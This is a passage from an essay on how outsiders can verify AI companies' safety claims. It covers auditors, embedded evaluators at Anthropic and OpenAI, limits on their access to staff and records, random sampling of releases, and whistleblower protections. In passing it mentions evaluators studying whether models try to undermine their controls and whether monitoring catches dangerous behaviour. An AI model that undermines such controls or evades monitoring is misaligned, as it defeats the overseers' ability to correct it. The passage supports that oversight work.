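| Contracted evaluator | The company and the evaluator | Whatever they agree | Whatever they agree |
| Auditor required by law | The statute | Whatever the statute grants | Depends on the statute |
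| Regulator | The regulator, within its remit | Can compel records | Often none until it acts |
| Court | The parties' claims | Can order disclosure of relevant records | Partial, and often slow |

Internal auditors could start soonest because they already know the systems and need no confidentiality agreement. But they work for the company they are checking, so their findings are more credible if they report to the board rather than to the executives who set launch dates. Outsiders rarely see them in either case.

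A contracted evaluator's independence depends on its contract. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The evaluation also covered a model rather than the company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity", which is closer to the evidence needed to support a company-wide claim. Some evaluators have since had deeper access. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions a tester who had recently spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

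Government evaluators do not always have legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release by agreement with developers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI said it had fixed it, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's statement as evidence that the fix worked.

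Audits required by law could avoid this dependence on the company's consent. The auditor's independence under a statute such as Illinois's audit law depends on the terms, especially whether the company picks its own auditor and whether the auditor may sample from all releases or only read what the company submits.

Regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over internal records. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe into AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes, could also bring such records into evidence. But a court looks for evidence about the claims before it, and lawyers on each side will search for the records that help them. Even thousands of disclosed documents may therefore not show the failure rate across all releases.

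### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team this kind of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. The company encouraged its employees to share information with them. It gave up the right to block METR's publications but can request cuts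 in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations:

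- Apollo Research is to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR is to look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and to examine whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch such behaviour.
- Transluce is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
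- Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these projects would test whether teams skip evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports the closest one, a study Transluce plans for 2027 of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The study could show how OpenAI makes that decision for the releases Transluce gets to see.

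Restrictions on talking to staff are a bigger obstacle to checking an insider's claim. Infobae reports that Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story. An employee who has seen her team skip a test would have little reason to raise it on those terms, particularly after the dismissals of October 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

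OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He is right on the published terms, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague in another team without asking the company first.

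### When the company chooses its investigators

Critics object that a company that chooses its investigators also chooses the evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

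The objection is strongest where the company picks the records. Suppose it made 100 releases and skipped the evaluation for ten of them. If the company chooses which 20 records to show, it can choose 20 clean ones, so a clean set is no evidence that it evaluated every release. If the investigator draws the 20 at random, the chance that all are clean is only about 10%. A clean result is roughly ten times as likely at a company that skipped no evaluations as at this one. Random sampling therefore removes much of the problem, even when the company has chosen the investigator, provided the list of releases is complete.

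Sampling can't help if the company keeps a question off the agenda. OpenAI's seven questions did not include whether its safeguards were adequate, and even a complete set of transcripts would not have allowed the reviewers to answer that. Time can also limit an investigation. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has said a full inquiry, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

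Investigators may also soften their findings because they hope to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about this. They took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stood by their conclusions. Because this pressure favours praise, readers can give more weight to their criticisms than to their praise.

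Commercial ties create a similar pressure. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner, but it could still lose business over a damning report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this work.

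Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows it to explain publicly the conditions it worked under, so readers can judge how those conditions limited its work. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but Infobae reports that it agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes, so outsiders may have to trust Apollo's reading of records they cannot see. This would still be better than relying on OpenAI's own summary, because Apollo can tell them what it was unable to check.

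### What whistleblower law requires

An insider can have legal protection without any of this evidence. Protection under whistleblower laws generally depends on what she reasonably believed when she spoke, so she can be protected even if an investigation later shows that she was wrong.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a danger or violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. This protection does not cover statements to the press.

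Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They include a tester who runs dangerous-capability evaluations, but probably not a salesperson who hears that a team skipped one. California's general whistleblower law may protect the salesperson if she reasonably believes the company broke a law. Under this narrow definition, covered employees are likely to have first-hand knowledge of safety work, but they need not have seen the particular thing they report.

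The act also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Investigators can then compare a company's records with written rules it chose for itself. They can also use the records to confirm or refute an employee's report that the company breached the framework, but not a report that its culture is poor.

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. When they report, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the EU rules the directive covers. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. People can report reasonable suspicions about any organisation they have dealt with through work. An OpenAI employee's reasonable suspicion about a partner could therefore qualify, even if she never worked there.

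These thresholds make sense for protecting staff, who would report very little if they first had to prove their claims. But a report can meet them and still be false. If fifty colleagues read one engineer's message about a skipped review, all of them might have reasonable grounds to report it, and the law could protect every report even though they all rest on one person's word.

The share of reports that investigators substantiate would not measure how often insiders are right, because investigators can fail to confirm a true report. If 60 of 100 reports are true, and investigators confirm half of the true ones and none of the false ones, they will substantiate only 30%. An unsubstantiated report counts against the insider only to the extent that investigators could have confirmed it if it were true, which depends on the records they could reach.
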